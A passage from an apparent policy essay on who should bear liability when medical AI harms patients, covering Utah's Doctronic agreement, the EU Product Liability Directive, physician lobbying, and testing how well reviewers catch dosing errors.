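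Utah puts more of the responsibility on the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which also includes the state's licensing division as a party, makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system and leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy from the company. The main text does not specify how a court should divide the blame between Doctronic and a physician who authorised a harmful renewal.

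The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will generally have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but will not have to prove that the developer was negligent.

American doctors want developers to carry more of the liability. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. In November 2026, the American Medical Association proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. It argued that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much is outside their control (Vaidya,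 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

This argument is partly right, though doctors obviously benefit from it. Suppose an AI calculates a dose of 16.5 mL from the child's weight in pounds and a doctor approves it. The doctor could have questioned the weight. But someone else entered it, the developer may have designed a screen that didn't show the child's age beside it, and the hospital may have left the doctor too little time for each order. If only the doctor is liable, the developer and the hospital have less reason to fix the screen and the workload. Making the developer liable for everything would also be a mistake, because the hospital would then have less reason to weigh children in kilograms.

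Measuring the detection rate would help a court divide the blame. If a hospital's own tests had shown that its reviewers caught only 20% of wrong weights, it could hardly claim that their approval was an adequate safeguard. But this gives hospitals a reason not to run the tests, since a patient's lawyer might use the results against them. American law already keeps some safety data confidential when hospitals report it to patient safety organisations. Legislators could protect the results of planted-error tests in a similar way, or make the tests compulsory so that no hospital gains by not testing.
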